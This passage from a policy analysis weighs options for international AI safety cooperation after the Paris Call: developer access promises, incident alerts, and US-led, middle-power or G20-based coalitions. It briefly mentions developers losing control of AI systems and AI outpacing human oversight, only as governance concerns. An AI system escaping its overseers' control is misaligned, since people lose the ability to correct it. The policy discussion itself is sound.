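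The promise on access is much weaker. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. They do not promise to allow tests before release. Anthropic could therefore withhold its next model from AISI without clearly breaking this promise.

The signatories support rapid alert systems, common incident categories, and timely exchanges about serious cyber incidents and cases where developers lose control of an AI system. They will only explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so nobody yet has the job of receiving alerts and passing them on. Governments promise whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

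The declaration contains no timetable, budget or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

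His criticism seems right, and the signatories could easily answer part of it by naming an office to run the repository and a date for opening it. Even without that, the declaration has some value as a public record, because journalists and legislators could point to a specific broken promise if a signatory developer turned out to have no way of shutting down a model in training.

### Three possible cores

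The six confirmed states produce roughly 7% of the world's economic output at market exchange rates. Including Britain and Japan would have roughly doubled that share. A group of this size can write a useful standard, but developers could ignore it without serious consequences. A larger group could form around the United States, around Britain's G20 presidency, or around the middle powers, which have economic and diplomatic influence but lack an AI industry like that of the United States or China.

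| | With the United States | Middle powers | British-led, through the G20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Most frontier models, if Washington agrees | Their own companies' models, plus what American developers offer | No automatic access beyond what AISI has |
| Expertise | US institute and weapons laboratories, plus AISI | Good in places, but thin without Britain | AISI's staff, with help for other countries |
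| Secrecy | Strong among the Five Eyes | Existing channels cover only some members | Very poor, since China and Russia belong to the G20 |
| Legitimacy | Weak if other states only receive results | Better among countries that import AI | Broadest membership |

Only a core group that includes the United States could test most frontier models before release and also draw on American weapons secrets. But the other members would have to accept that the United States could cut them off. In the mid-1980s, it sharply reduced intelligence sharing with New Zealand after New Zealand turned away an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons. New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes, but membership did not guarantee access to intelligence.

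A Five Eyes core would also exclude France, Japan and South Korea, all of which have evaluation institutes. The G7 would bring in France and Japan, along with Germany and Italy. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss AI security, and that the chair's statement raised the option of a high-level expert group. A small G7 group looks like a sensible place to agree on when to warn one another about a model. But the United States is due to take over the chair from France in 2027 and could easily let the idea drop.

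American officials still take part in these discussions. The US Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, even though his government signed nothing. That is consistent with the US approach to the Network.

The case for a core of middle powers is that they all depend on models from elsewhere. States with similar interests should find it easier to agree on strict rules, which is also why Downs and colleagues would start with the states keenest to cooperate.

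Some researchers want the middle powers to go well beyond testing. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) promoted *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Bengio and institutes in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. They argue that a few players control so much AI capability that other states should pool computing infrastructure, data and talent to protect their sovereignty, economies and security. CeSIA was a contributor, which may help explain why it found the Paris Call so inadequate. For evaluation alone, the middle powers would mainly need to pool people and test material.

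Since 2020 Brookings, an American think tank, has helped run a forum on AI cooperation for officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States, all of which later joined the Network. In October 2026 Japan and Germany agreed to start a high-level AI dialogue, as News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework* reports. But Japan did not join the Paris Call two weeks later, so a government's willingness to talk does not reliably show what it will sign.

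Without the United States, such a group would depend on developers to supply unreleased models. The Paris Call is a small sign that some might, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it even though the US government didn't. But their willingness wouldn't help if the US government ordered them to stop supplying models.

The group would also be short of experienced testers unless Britain joined. Prime Minister Carney has announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer, which is 32 times the five-year budget of Canada's safety institute. Canada would then be evaluating AI models while investing heavily in a company that makes them. Members could reduce this conflict of interest by having another country's institute test Cohere's models.

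Sharing classified information would be awkward but possible. Five of the six confirmed Paris signatories belong to NATO, which has long-standing rules for handling it, but Bahrain, Japan, South Korea and Australia are not NATO members. The United States is, so the group would probably want separate rules for anything it wished to keep from the US government.

A strict agreement among middle powers might also bind its members less than it seems to, because a rule that American developers must submit to tests requires very little of Canada or Finland until a developer refuses.

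Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency would be to control AI through his proposed Manchester Compact. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he said AISI thinks, but is not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

To support the plan, Burnham is creating a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. He also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the days before the announcement. The standards that AISI plans to publish before the Miami summit will give other governments something concrete to accept or reject almost a year before leaders are due to agree the compact.

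The G20's main advantage is its membership, which includes the two largest AI powers, the United States and China, as well as India, the EU and the African Union. Britain has brought the United States and China into one agreement before, when both endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023. But only two of the six confirmed Paris signatories, Canada and France, have their own G20 seats. Singapore isn't a member, and Kenya would have to rely on the African Union to represent it.

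G20 leaders normally adopt declarations by consensus, so the United States, which has said it will oppose new oversight bodies, could remove anything it disliked from the compact. Britain will also hold the presidency for only a year. South Korea, which hosted an AI summit in 2024, is due to take over in 2028 and might continue the work.

Britain did not sign the two declarations, which could help it act as a go-between, because Washington is more likely to listen to a government that hasn't joined the other side. But Britain might protect that position by proposing only what the United States will accept. It could instead offer all G20 members a modest common text on reporting incidents, and invite willing governments to sign a stricter annex on independent testing. The United States could then refuse the annex without weakening it for the signatories, though they would still have to persuade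 American developers to allow tests of their models.
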